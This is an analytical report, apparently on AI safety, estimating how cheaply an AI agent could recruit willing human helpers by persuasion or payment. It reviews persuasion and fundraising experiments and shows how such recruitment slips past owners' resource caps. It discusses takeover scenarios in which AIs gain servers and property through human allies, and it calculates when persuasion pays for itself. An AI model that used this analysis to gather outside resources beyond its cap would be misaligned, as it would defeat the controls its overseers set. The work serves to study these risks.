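# What it costs an AI system to recruit willing human helpers by persuasion and payment

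## What a willing helper costs and why it matters

An AI agent is a program, usually with a language model at its core, that works toward a goal by taking its own actions, such as searching the web, writing and running code, sending messages and, if its owner allows it, spending money. Owners often give an agent a *resource cap*, which limits the money, computing power or other means it may hold or use. But an agent that can write to people can also ask them for help, and a person who agrees brings resources that the cap does not cover, such as savings, a car, a login at work or a legal name to put on a lease.

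How far this weakens the cap depends on what help costs. Many people never read a stranger's message. Of those who agree to a request, some do the task badly or not at all, and occasionally someone reports the request to a platform or the police. *Friction* is anything that makes acting through people slow, expensive or risky. It can be measured as the cost per *effective helper*, a person who agrees to a request and carries it out well enough to be of use. The *client* is whoever sets the task and pays for it, and the person doing the work often does not know whether the client is a human or an AI. The cost per effective helper is everything the client spends on reaching, persuading, paying and checking people, plus expected losses from reports, all divided by the number of effective helpers.

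### What a resource cap leaves out

Owners cap their agents' spending mostly to control the bill. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) describes an engineering team that deployed four research agents in late 2025. Two of them got stuck in a loop, asking each other for clarification for eleven days, which cost $47,000. *Token Budgets* (2026) catalogues 63 incidents in which agents overran their budgets. Owners also can't count on agents to stop by themselves. *BAGEN* (2026) tested five leading agents in four environments and found that they kept spending on tasks they were unlikely to finish. Stronger agents tended to be better at judging how much budget they still needed, but the correlation was only about 0.35. Training can make an agent more careful, but *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026), which tried such training, concludes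 that a strict budget still requires a cutoff.

Ye and Tan offer a formal version of such a cutoff. Their "contract" gives an agent a separate budget for each resource and ends the run when any one of them is used up. The sample budget allows 100,000 tokens (the fragments of words that a language model reads and writes), 50 calls to outside software, ten rounds of work and $5.00 of outside spending. An agent might try to get round its budget by handing work to other agents, so the contract also contains a conservation rule:

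u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ ≤ B

Here uⱼ is the amount of a resource that agent j uses, and B is the budget of the whole system. The rule held in all 50 trials with a chain of three research agents, though a monitor had to halt one agent that had used 56,000 tokens against a share of 40,000. Such overshoot is hard to avoid because the monitor receives the token count only after a call to the model ends.

The sum includes agents but not people. Suppose an agent spends 2,000 tokens on an email that persuades a shopkeeper to rent a server for it, charging $300 to the shop's card. The left-hand side grows by 2,000 tokens but includes neither the $300 nor the server. If the agent had repaid the shopkeeper, the payment would have counted as outside spending, so a cap on money limits paid help much more than help given out of conviction.

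Suppose an agent has a money budget B and each effective helper costs C, so it can afford B/C helpers. If each helper brings means worth h to the agent, it exchanges B for outside means worth hB/C. When C is larger than h, the agent loses by recruiting, and the cap does limit the means it can use. The cap limits little beyond the agent's own account if C is a small fraction of h, because the agent can then gain outside means worth much more than B.

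An owner can reduce this risk by limiting the agent's tools. The contracts of Ye and Tan list the tools an agent may use, so that an agent hired for data analysis cannot use payment software. The list could also leave out email and messaging, but an agent that handles sales or customer service needs them to do its job. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), describes the arrangement people usually make with each other, in which you pay a contractor whose interests differ from yours but don't give them access to the company bank account. Carlsmith calls this controlling *options*, as distinct from controlling *incentives*, which means making a bad option not worth choosing. Whether it works depends on the contractor's abilities, as Carlsmith notes with the example of a contractor who is good at hacking. A persuasive contractor presents the same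 difficulty, because restricting access to the account does little if the contractor can talk the bookkeeper into making the transfer.

### Two starting views

Writers on AI risk have disagreed for about a decade over whether people can be easily persuaded or cheaply paid to do such things. Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer, argued in the talk *Superintelligence* (2016), on the site Idle Words, that needing people would strongly constrain an AI. He gives the example of Stephen Hawking trying to get a cat into a carrier. Hawking could know everything about feline behaviour and still fail if the cat did not want to go. An AI on a server would start out in the same position: "It would have to talk to people to get what it wants." Cegłowski adds that a wide gap in intelligence could make persuasion harder, since a very different mind might be no better at thinking like a human than we are at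 thinking like a cat.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis had made a related objection to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which treats greater intelligence as a route to greater power. Bostrom compares a superintelligent computer facing humans to a man facing a mouse. Davis asks what follows if the better comparison is an elephant facing a mouse. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's guide to one chapter of the book, quotes the objection.

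The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, took the opposite view in *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017). The paper argues that a cat is a poor stand-in for a human. People act on abstract ideas and chains of reasoning, so an AI can persuade or hire them through text alone. With an internet connection, an AI could hire freelancers or even permanent staff, and if it needed a cat in a carrier, it "could hire someone on TaskRabbit", a marketplace for errands.

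As an argument that hiring is possible, this seems to me hard to resist, and Cegłowski's own talk gives it some help.

In it he recalls driving home at night listening to a radio show about conspiracy theories, and pulling over because he was convinced a UFO was about to abduct him. He learned from this that he was very easy to persuade. Language models also now converse much as people do, which removes most of the worry about alien minds. The cat argument is still right that people can refuse. The TaskRabbit example is little evidence against this, because putting a cat in a carrier is such an innocent errand that nobody has a reason to turn it down or report it.

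Other statements of the cheap-help view assume a more capable AI. Bostrom lists "social manipulation" among six superpowers, and *Superintelligence 8* gives its uses as escaping human control, getting support and encouraging desired courses of action. Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation. Almost by definition, a system like that would need little effort or money to recruit helpers.

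Holden Karnofsky drops this assumption in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, which explains, among other things, how an AI without a body could be dangerous. Karnofsky's AIs have roughly human abilities and recruit human allies, who rent servers and acquire property for them. Since the property would officially belong to humans, the authorities could find it very hard to detect the danger and respond. This is the resource-cap argument on a grand scale, and it depends heavily on that scale. Karnofsky imagines several hundred million copies of an AI that can earn money and offer allies valuable inventions or a place on the winning side. An agent with a few dollars and a fixed number of tokens has much less to offer.

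Carlsmith's position is somewhere between the two views. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* lists payment, promises, persuasion and coercion as four ways an AI system might come to control human labour. It also calls the step from seeking power to getting it "non-trivial", partly because an AI's efforts become harder once people have noticed them and want to stop them. Each additional person who hears a request may tell others about it.

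This report covers payment, promises and persuasion, including cases where the helper does not know that the client is an AI, or what the task is for, as long as the helper agreed to the task. It excludes coercion, which is one of Carlsmith's four routes, and the threats and blackmail on Karnofsky's list. A person under threat has not agreed to help, and what it takes to recruit someone with a threat depends on different factors from what it takes with an offer.

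### The cost formula

Neither the cat nor the errand comes with a price. The following formula supplies a place for one:

C = (a + c + rL)/(pq) + v/q + w

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| C | cost per effective helper | $27 |
| a | cost of attention: getting one person to read or listen to the request at all | $2 |
| c | cost of the conversation with that person | $0.10 |
| r | chance that a person reached reports the request | rL = 0 |
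| L | loss to the client if that happens | rL = 0 |
| p | take-up rate: share of people reached who agree | 0.2 |
| q | completion rate: share of those who agreed who then do the task acceptably | 0.5 |
| v | cost of checking one person's work | $0.50 |
| w | pay on completion | $5 |

For a client, reaching and talking to N people costs N(a + c), and reports cost NrL on average. Np people agree, and checking them costs Npv. Of these, Npq do the task acceptably and collect Npqw in total. Dividing the sum of these four amounts by the Npq effective helpers gives the formula.

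The division by pq matters most because the client spends a and c even on people who decline, and that expense is spread over the few who deliver. The pay, w, is not divided by pq because the client pays only for acceptable work. On a platform where everyone who submits something gets paid, w becomes w/q. The risk of a report applies to everyone reached, including those who decline, who may well be the most likely to complain. The formula leaves out time, unless one puts a price on waiting, and it treats rL as a constant, although the chance of at least one report rises as the client approaches more people.

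With the invented values in the table, the client has to reach ten people for each effective helper, because 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. Ten people's attention costs $20, and ten conversations cost $1. Two of the ten agree, and checking both costs another $1. One of the two delivers and earns $5. The total is $27.

If only one term changes at a time, making conversation free saves $1, while doubling the take-up rate to 0.4 saves $10.50 because the client then needs to reach only five people instead of ten. If each person reached has a 1% chance of making a report that costs the client $1,000, the expected cost of gaining one helper rises by $100, which is $10 for each of the ten people reached and nearly four times the original total.

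So a chatbot that makes conversation nearly free does not by itself make helpers cheap. In this example, a human persuader at $3 a conversation would bring C to $56, and replacing that person with the chatbot would save $29. Conversation would then cost almost nothing, so any further saving would have to come from cheaper attention, more people saying yes, or more of those people doing the work.

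A spending cap does little to limit recruitment when the agent can reach people for free and they help from conviction. In that case, a and w fall to zero and C falls from $27 to $2 per helper, so $100 covers fifty helpers instead of three.

### Take-up rate and treatment effect

Experiments on persuasion often report a *treatment effect*, which can be mistaken for p. It is the difference in outcome, usually in percentage points, between people who had the persuasive conversation and a comparison group who did not. Suppose 20 of 100 people agree to a request after a conversation with a chatbot, and 15 of another 100 agree when they get only the request. The take-up rate is 20%, but the treatment effect is 5 points, since about 15 of the 20 would have helped anyway.

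A client who needs a task done can use all 20, including those who needed no persuading, so p is 0.2. The treatment effect measures only what the conversation added, and using it in the formula instead would give $90 per helper, more than three times the correct figure. Without the conversation, the client saves ten cents per person but has a take-up rate of only 0.15, which raises the cost per helper to about $32.67 if the completion rate stays the same. The conversation therefore saves $5.67 per helper, although 15 of the 20 would have agreed just from being asked.

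The right divisor depends on how the comparison group was treated. If nobody asked them for anything and some still signed the petition or gave to the charity, a client who wants extra signatures or donations gains only the difference between the groups, so the treatment effect is the right divisor. If the client has made up the errand, such as collecting a particular parcel, nobody does it unasked. The comparison rate is then zero, and the treatment effect equals the rate among the people who were asked.

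Experiments can also leave out the cost of getting people's attention. Researchers commonly pay people to take part, so everyone in the study is already listening when the request arrives. If the formula uses a take-up rate from such a study, it must also include the cost of getting that audience. A treatment effect on opinions doesn't give a value for p, because a person can adopt a view without acting on it.

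## Petition experiments: getting people to act

Signing a petition is a small act, but it requires a name and an email address, and signatures can be counted. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, used real petitions to measure how often a short conversation with a chatbot leads people to sign. The team, from Oxford, Stanford, the London School of Economics and the UK's AI Security Institute, ran one experiment in September 2025 with 8,000 people and another in March 2026 with 9,950. Some people took part in both, so the 17,950 sets of answers came from 14,779 UK adults. The researchers recruited them through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and registered their main analyses in advance.

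Each participant got one of eight petitions at random, on causes such as nuclear disarmament, voting reform and the welfare of mother pigs. About four in five then discussed it with a leading language model instructed to persuade them to sign without revealing that aim. The others, the comparison group, chatted with a model about something neutral, such as recycling. Conversations averaged seven minutes and about five exchanges.

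Both groups then got the same invitation to sign. Anyone who accepted had to open a separate page, type in a first name, surname and email address, agree to receive emails from the campaign group and press a button. People could give up at any point, and the researchers counted only those who finished. The result therefore already combines the take-up and completion terms of the cost formula, and the client has nothing left to check.

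In the first experiment, persuasive conversations raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points over the comparison group. In the second, which used newer models, two different petitions and new persuasion strategies, the gain was 19.7 points. The new strategies account for only part of the rise, because the effect of one prompt used in both experiments, which told the model to supply facts about the issue, also grew from about 12 points to 16. Hackenburg and colleagues also reviewed earlier randomised experiments on petition signing, including some with face-to-face canvassers. Many had smaller effects than these two, though results varied widely.

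The second experiment compared eight strategies: stirring emotion, making a concrete plan, describing the participant as someone who acts on their values, building up from small commitments, imagining later regret, giving facts about the issue, giving facts about what one action achieves, and freely mixing the other seven. The free mix had the largest effect, at 23.7 points, and facts about the issue had the smallest, at 16.2 points, about two thirds as large.

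Persuasion had less effect on other kinds of help. In the first experiment, participants received a bonus of between 50p and £4 and could donate any part of it to the campaign group. Those who had a persuasive conversation gave 8p more on average. They were also 11.3 percentage points more likely to let the group keep the money raised for it when they could switch it to another charity. In the second experiment, participants made a similar choice about who should get 25p, and the increase was 6.1 percentage points.

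The first experiment also included a dull, repetitive task, the closest thing in either experiment to doing a job for somebody. Participants could click the screen up to 100 times, and each click earned the campaign group 3p. The persuasive conversation added only 2.3 clicks, worth about 7p, and the effect is no longer statistically significant when a petition about child poverty is left out.

### The price of an extra signature

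An effect of 19.7 points means that 100 persuasive conversations add about 20 signatures to those the invitation would have brought in anyway, so each extra signature takes about five conversations (1/0.197). With the smaller effect of 12.8 points from the first experiment, it takes about eight (1/0.128).

Participants earned roughly £12 an hour, which is 20p a minute or £1.40 for a seven-minute conversation. Multiplying that by the number of conversations gives the cost in pay:

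| Conversations | Effect on signing | Conversations per extra signature | Pay per extra signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, average | 12.8 points | 7.8 | £10.94 |
| Second experiment, average | 19.7 points | 5.1 | £7.11 |
| Second experiment, facts about the issue | 16.2 points | 6.2 | £8.64 |
| Second experiment, free mix | 23.7 points | 4.2 | £5.91 |

The last column covers only the participants' time in conversation. It leaves out the cost of running the model, the bonuses in the first experiment, and the questionnaires, which a client would not need. If the four bonus sizes were equally common, they averaged about £1.88, and counting them as payment for attention would raise the first row to nearly £26. But the researchers paid the bonuses so they could measure donations, and a client who wanted only signatures would have no reason to pay them.

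The table gives the cost per *extra* signature. The total share of people who sign is 19.7% plus the share who would sign without being persuaded. Suppose that second share is 10% and the invitation takes a minute of someone's time, worth 20p. Asking people without a conversation then costs £0.20/0.10 = £2.00 per signature. With the conversation, each person costs £1.60 and 29.7% of them sign, so each signature costs £5.39.

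On these assumptions, persuasion more than doubles the price. In the previous section's example, the conversation saved $5.67 per helper, but there attention had a fixed price however long the request took. On a site that pays by the minute, a long conversation costs much more than a short request. Asking alone is cheaper whenever more than about 3% of people would sign without persuasion. (A bare request might do worse than the invitation did in the comparison group, whose members had already spent several minutes chatting.) Persuasion makes more sense when the client has only a few people to ask and needs as many of them as possible to agree.

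### Opinions and actions

Most experiments on AI persuasion measure opinions. The largest, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with 76,977 participants. In related experiments in Canada and Poland, roughly one person in ten switched their stated vote after talking to a chatbot. David Rand, a Cornell professor who worked on both projects, pointed out in Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) that voting intentions are not the same as votes.

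The petition experiments give little reason to expect that a client could use studies of opinion change to choose a model or a prompt for recruiting. For each of the 15 combinations of model and prompt type in their first experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues compared the effect on support for the petition with the effect on signing. The correlation was 0.05, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means that the two effects rose exactly in step. Across the eight strategies in the second experiment it was 0.18, and neither correlation is statistically distinguishable from zero.

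The approximate 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.5 to 0.5 for the correlation based on fifteen points and from −0.6 to 0.8 for the one based on eight, so a moderate link remains possible in both cases. The correlations are also across prompts and models rather than across people. A participant whose support rose may well have been more likely to sign than one whose support did not change.

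After the conversation, participants rated how much new information they had picked up, and these ratings are better evidence that opinions and actions have different causes. Conditions in which participants reported learning more also moved opinions more, with correlations of 0.87 and 0.85 in the two experiments, so there were evidently enough conditions to reveal a strong relationship. The correlations between learning and signing were −0.15 and −0.16.

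Likewise, prompts that changed opinions more did not necessarily get more signatures. In the first experiment, asking the model for facts about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for other prompts, but raised signing by almost the same amount, 12 points compared with 13. In the second, facts about the issue were among the best strategies for changing opinions and the worst for getting signatures. A client who chose a prompt for its results in opinion studies could easily pick this one and pay £8.64 per extra signature instead of £5.91.

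### Finding people who already agree

Opinions moved mainly among participants who did not support the petition at the start, while the extra signatures came mainly from those who did. Hackenburg and colleagues found that this difference was not explained by strong supporters having no room left to move up the seven-point scale. The analysis was exploratory, so it deserves less weight than the overall effect on signing, but it matches a distinction that political scientists already draw between persuading opponents and mobilising supporters.

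For a client looking for helpers, it may then pay to spend money on finding sympathisers before spending any on argument. Suppose half of an audience sympathises, and a conversation raises signing by 30 points among sympathisers and by 10 among everyone else. These figures are invented, but they average out at 20 points, close to the result of the second experiment. At £1.40 per conversation, talking to everybody costs £7.00 per extra signature. Now suppose the client first asks each person a 15-second question, which costs 5p, and talks only to the sympathisers. Finding one costs 10p, and an extra signature costs

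(£1.40 + £0.10)/0.30 = £5.00

If the cause is less popular and only one person in twenty sympathises with it, each extra signature costs £12.73 by talking to everybody and £8.00 by searching for sympathisers first. If only one person in a hundred sympathises, searching becomes the more expensive method, because the client spends £5 on questions to find each sympathiser. Each extra signature then costs £21.33, against £13.73 for talking to everybody.

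That last comparison assumes that people who don't already sympathise will respond at least a little, as they might to a petition to protect trees. If a request is so strange that only sympathisers will consider it, conversations with everyone else are wasted, and searching for sympathisers first is cheaper at almost any level of support.

### Costlier acts and unpaid audiences

Signing a petition is free and takes little time, though it brings some unwanted email. Hackenburg and colleagues describe the acts they measured as relatively undemanding, and suggest vaccination and dieting as harder tests. Several other experiments have asked more of people.

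In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) asked people for money as well as signatures. They ran experiments on public policy, finance and health with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. The comparison group read cards with one-sided arguments, so the effects measure what a conversation with Google's Gemini 3 Pro adds to something like a leaflet. On public policy, 34% of card readers were willing to sign a petition, compared with 39–40% of those who talked to the model, or one extra person for every 15 to 19 conversations. Participants only had to say, anonymously, that they would sign. Among card readers, 12% gave up part of a bonus for what they believed was a real nonprofit, compared with 15% of those who talked to the model, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

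The health experiment had a similar gap between preference and payment. Participants chose between two food supplements, and some talked to a version of the model instructed to use manipulative tactics. Of the people who initially preferred the other supplement, 55% switched to the one this version recommended, compared with 46% of card readers. But the share who gave up bonus money for a trial of their chosen supplement was 11%, against 10% of card readers, again no reliable difference. In the finance experiment, the model raised the share of people who put a bonus into their chosen investment from 52% to 62%. That money could double, however, so people who invested it may have expected to profit.

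A shopping experiment supports the same conclusion, though less directly. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) let 2,012 people choose a free e-book. When a chatbot pushed certain titles, 61% of people picked one of them, compared with 22% when a search page just placed those titles near the top. Participants could then swap their book for $1. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant differences between the groups, so the chatbot's success with the free choice did not make people value the book more. The chatbot had not argued against taking the dollar, so the experiment did not test whether it could persuade people to give up money.

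Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) that an AI's appeal can strongly affect small donations, though only £1 was at stake.

Voting takes more trouble than any of these acts. Northeastern Global News' *Political texts can boost voter turnout, but only slightly, study finds* (2026) describes a trial with about 7.1 million people before the 2018 US midterm elections. The researchers texted some of them about voting, then checked official records to see who had voted. The trial predates today's AI chatbots, and the researchers wrote the messages themselves. The texts raised turnout by 0.25 percentage points, or one extra voter for every 400 people texted. Messages that only encouraged early voting added no voters, because the same people voted sooner.

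The harder act is not the only reason for the difference between five conversations and 400 texts. A text involves much less contact than a conversation, and nobody paid the recipients to read it. People in the petition experiments were paid to stay in the chat, and Hackenburg and colleagues warn that such engagement may be hard to get outside a paid survey. One firm that uses AI to text voters told Javaid (2026), in *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, that 2.5 million messages had led to 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or roughly one for every hundred texts. If those conversations worked as well as the paid ones, an extra signature would take about 500 texts.

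Evidence from a live petition site also suggests that attention is harder to get than agreement. *L’IA allunga le petizioni online, ma non porta più firme* (2026), a report by the Italian news agency AGI, covers a Cornell study of 1.5 million petitions on Change.org. In late 2023 the site gave users an AI writing assistant, first in the US, the UK and Canada and eleven weeks later in Australia, so the researchers could compare countries with and without it. Petitions became longer and more alike, but they were no more likely to reach ten signatures, and the share that drew at least one comment within 30 days fell by about 5%. The results were the same for 4,611 users who posted petitions both before and after the assistant arrived.

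The assistant helped with the text and did not talk to anyone, so the study provides little evidence about how persuasive a chatbot is and more about how people come to see a petition. Isabel Corpus, the study's first author, explained that people rarely sign because they happen to be browsing the site. More often, a person or organisation they trust has shared the petition with them. The researchers suspect that people who let the AI do the writing were also less keen to share the petition.

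## Charity donations: AI against professional fundraisers

Charities have long paid people to talk strangers into helping, so fundraising is a good place to compare the results and cost of persuasion by an AI and by a professional. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues made this comparison in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, published in June 2026 and revised in November. Three of their four experiments measured changes of opinion, and the fourth measured donations to Save the Children.

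For the fourth experiment, the researchers worked with AppcoUK, a firm whose canvassers had raised £824,297 for Save the Children from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. Eighteen canvassers took part. They earned £140 an hour, and the four most persuasive won prizes of £250 to £1,000. They competed against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which had done best in the earlier experiments. The researchers told the model to persuade only by giving concrete facts about what a donation achieves.

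The 2,888 participants came from Prolific, as in the petition experiments. Each had one text conversation, and nobody told them whether a person or a machine was writing. Some talked to the AI, some talked to a canvasser, and a comparison group talked to an AI about a neutral subject. The persuasive conversations typically lasted ten minutes. Afterwards participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children and keep the rest.

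A conversation with the AI raised the average share of the bonus that people donated by 21.3 percentage points, or about 21p, over the comparison group. A conversation with a canvasser raised it by 6.6 points. In the petition experiments, where the model was used to get signatures rather than donations, persuasion had added only 8p to people's gifts.

Neither estimate is very precise. The June version of the paper put the AI's effect at 17.2 points and the canvassers' at 6.4. The 95% confidence interval for the canvassers ran from 0 to 12.8, so their conversations may have added almost nothing. The AI's lead of 10.8 points was more certain, with an interval from 6.4 to 15.1.

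A client who needs helpers rather than money would care more about how many people gave. According to the June figures, the AI persuaded six more people in every hundred to give than the canvassers did, and its donors gave 13p more on average. Six extra donors can add at most £6 per hundred conversations, so at least £4.80 of the AI's total lead of £10.80 per hundred came from larger gifts. The AI raised about three times as much extra money, but that doesn't mean it would recruit three times as many helpers.

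The set-up also suited the AI. The canvassers had to type, could not paste in prepared text, and could not start writing until the other person had replied. Nobody could give more than £1, so the canvassers could not show how well they win larger gifts. The donors AppcoUK's team had found for Save the Children gave £36.50 each on average.

### Speed and length

The three opinion experiments suggest why the AI did so well. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal, such as raising the state pension age, from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation of about 14 minutes. Several leading AI models moved opinions about 8 points further than ordinary people did. They beat the best performers in a three-week persuasion tournament by about 6 points, elite debaters by about 5 and AppcoUK's canvassers by about 6. The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen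 the topics and spent about eight paid hours preparing.

A client could not easily find a person more persuasive than the AI. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a separate effect for each of the 275 people who argued in the first two experiments, and none was higher than the AI's average.

The researchers tried to close the gap by coaching the debaters and by limiting the AI. They gave 43 of the debaters eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The coached debaters wrote longer messages with more facts, but still finished about 4 points behind. Limiting the length and speed of the AI's replies had a much larger effect. The debaters had taken about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, whereas the AI averaged 294 words and replied almost at once. When the researchers held it to roughly 50 words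 and 92 seconds per reply, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

The AI seems to win mainly by fitting more into a conversation. It made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 at human speed. Groups of persuaders, human or AI, moved opinions more when they made more such claims, and the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation between groups in how far they moved opinions. But the researchers changed length and speed together, and long waits may have bored participants as well as leaving them with fewer facts.

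The slowed AI tied with the coached debaters, who shifted opinions about twice as much as ordinary people did, so it would probably still be more persuasive than most of the people a client could hire.

An AI also has little opportunity to use its speed in short written appeals. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, showed people six social media posts for cancer charities, none longer than 280 characters, and let them divide a ten-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 wrote half the posts. In the first experiment, with 658 participants, the human writers were students and graduates trained in behavioural science. In the second, with 642, they were ordinary Americans with a financial incentive to raise as much as possible. The AI's posts raised slightly more money in both experiments.

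Caffier and colleagues also tested posts that the writers had tailored to the reader's age, sex, politics and religiosity. In the first experiment, posts tailored to the wrong kind of person lowered donations. In the second, tailoring raised them. An AI can tailor a message at almost no cost, but it needs correct information about the reader.

Speed may matter less for donations than for opinions. The Save the Children experiment did not test a slowed-down AI, and in the petition experiments, effects on opinions did not correlate with effects on actions. Participants rated the AI above the canvassers on all seven persuasion strategies the researchers asked about, although its instructions mentioned only one. The largest gap was in helping people make a concrete plan to give. These ratings may reflect little more than a good general impression of the conversation.

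Older research on conversations between people is not much help either. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, researchers collected 1,017 dialogues in which one person asked another to give part of their earnings to Save the Children. The original analysis, published in 2019, covered ten strategies in 252 of the dialogues and linked only one, providing information about the donation itself, to giving. *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?* (2026) points out that the analysts did not correct for testing ten strategies at once, so even that link may be due to chance.

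### The price of a conversation

At £140 an hour, ten minutes of a canvasser's time costs £23.33. The prizes added about £2.50 per conversation, and any paid time canvassers spent waiting for a partner would add more.

But the study's rate of £140 an hour is about ten times what fundraisers normally earn. *National Cycle Network Fundraiser* (2026), a job advertisement from the British charity Walk Wheel Cycle Trust, offers £13.45 an hour, or £14.80 in London, plus a bonus scheme. The Hive Linq's advertisement, *Charity Ambassador* (2026), guarantees £15 an hour. At £13.45 an hour, ten minutes of a fundraiser's time costs £2.24, excluding training and supervision.

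For Opus 4.6, Anthropic charges $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written. A token is about three quarters of an English word, according to Anthropic's *Pricing* page. The donation conversations typically ran to five turns. If the AI wrote five replies of 294 words each, its average in the opinion experiments, it would write 1,470 words, or 1,960 tokens, at a cost of 4.9 cents. Before each reply, the model also rereads its instructions and the conversation so far. If the instructions take 1,000 tokens and each message from the participant takes 50, the model reads about 9,700 tokens, which cost another 4.8 cents. The whole conversation therefore costs just under ten cents, or about 7p at an exchange rate of $1.33 to the pound.

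Using other current models would not change the comparison much. The same conversation costs about 6p with Opus 5.5, at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, and about 12p with the more powerful model in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, at $8 and $40. Private reasoning uses extra tokens, and 1,000 of them before each reply would add about 9p on Opus 4.6.

A thousand conversations would therefore cost about £23,000 with canvassers at the study's rate, £2,240 with canvassers on an ordinary wage and £70 with the AI. The last two figures are close to the invented prices in the earlier cost example.

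### Whether persuasion can pay for itself

If persuasion earned more than it cost, a money cap would do little to limit an agent that was able to keep the proceeds. In the terms of the cost formula, this happens when

g > a + c

where g is the extra money that a conversation brings in, and a and c are the costs of attention and conversation, as before. For the AI in the donation experiment, g was about 21p and c about 7p. Participants earned roughly £12 an hour, so ten minutes of their attention cost £2. Raising an extra 21p therefore took £2.07.

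| Persuader | Cost of persuader per conversation | Extra gift per conversation | Cost per extra £1 if the listener is paid | Cost per extra £1 if the listener is unpaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | £0.07 | £0.213 | £9.72 | £0.33 |
| Canvasser, ordinary wage | £2.24 | £0.066 | £64 | £34 |
| Canvasser, study's rate | £23.33 | £0.066 | £384 | £353 |

Persuasion pays for itself only if raising an extra pound costs less than a pound. In the table, only the AI with an unpaid listener achieves this, with a surplus of about 14p per conversation. An agent that started with £1 could afford 14 conversations, which would bring in £3, enough for over 40 more. It could carry on until it ran out of people willing to talk.

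The AI raises about three times as much per conversation as a canvasser on an ordinary wage, and costs about a thirtieth as much. If listeners are unpaid, raising a pound with the AI therefore costs about a hundredth as much as with the canvasser. The AI's lower price matters much less when listeners are paid, because each one gets £2 whether the AI or a canvasser is talking. Raising a pound with the AI then costs about a seventh as much, and the AI's greater persuasiveness contributes more to the saving than its lower price.

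Ten minutes of attention would have to cost less than 14p, about a fourteenth of what the participants earned, for the AI's persuasion to break even. The political texting firm in the previous section sent about a hundred messages for every conversation, so 14p would have to pay for a hundred texts. Professional fundraisers struggle to get attention too. Liam McEntegart, who runs the agency REAL Fundraising, says in CIOF's *F2F Fundraising Benchmarking Report 2025* (2025) that one of the biggest challenges is "stopping people in the first place". (CIOF is the Chartered Institute of Fundraising, the professional body for British fundraisers.)

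Even if people's attention cost nothing, an agent might not raise 21p per conversation for itself. The participants were giving away a bonus from the researchers. Outside a study, the agent would have to persuade people to give their own money or supply the bonus itself, and it would lose money by handing out £1 to get an extra 21p back. The participants also gave to a famous charity, Save the Children. An agent that wanted the money for itself could use the charity's name only by lying about where the gift would go, which would add the risk of being reported.

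Real donations can be much larger than £1. Face-to-face fundraisers mostly look for people who will give regularly. CIOF counted 685,150 new sign-ups in 2024, about a fifth of them for charity lotteries, and expected these supporters to give more than £50 million in their first 12 months, or about £73 each.

If an AI could find donors like these, it could afford to pay people to listen. At £2.07 per conversation, one extra donor for every 35 conversations would cover the cost within a year. That requires a treatment effect of 2.8 percentage points, and conversations raised petition signing by 12.8 and 19.7 points. However, a monthly payment is a much bigger request than a signature, and these experiments did not test one. Hackenburg and colleagues list large and recurring donations among the cases where an AI's persuasiveness may differ.

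### Keeping a helper

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited everyone from the four experiments to take a follow-up survey. The effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, typically after ten months for the first two experiments and five for the third. Changes of opinion faded substantially whether an AI or a human had persuaded people. People from the donation experiment, typically four and a half months after their conversation, received a new £1 bonus and could again give some of it to Save the Children. This time the researchers detected no effect of the earlier conversation.

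A small effect on donations may have persisted. If it had shrunk in the same proportion as the effect on opinions, about 3 of the original 21 points would remain. In the June analysis, the confidence interval for the AI's original effect extended about 6 points either way. A follow-up would normally have a wider interval, because some people don't come back, so it could easily miss an effect of 3 points. Another reason for caution is that the researchers had not registered this analysis in advance. But even 3 points would add only 3p to the second gift.

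The cost formula covers one completed task. If a client wants the same person's help again months later, the first conversation will do little to secure it, and the client may have to persuade them again. Twelve monthly conversations cost about £27 with a canvasser on an ordinary wage and less than £1 with the AI, excluding the cost of attention. Cheap conversation could therefore matter more for keeping a helper than for getting help once, especially if someone who has already helped will read further messages without being paid.

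Participants in the donation experiment had only one conversation each, so it is unclear whether repeated conversations would sustain or strengthen the effect. Hackenburg and colleagues call for tests of this. An experiment with weeks of covert persuasion, described in the next section, provides evidence only about political opinions. A helper's friends and colleagues may also advise against helping, and Hackenburg and colleagues caution that the AI's lead over strangers may not extend to persuaders whom the audience already knows and trusts.

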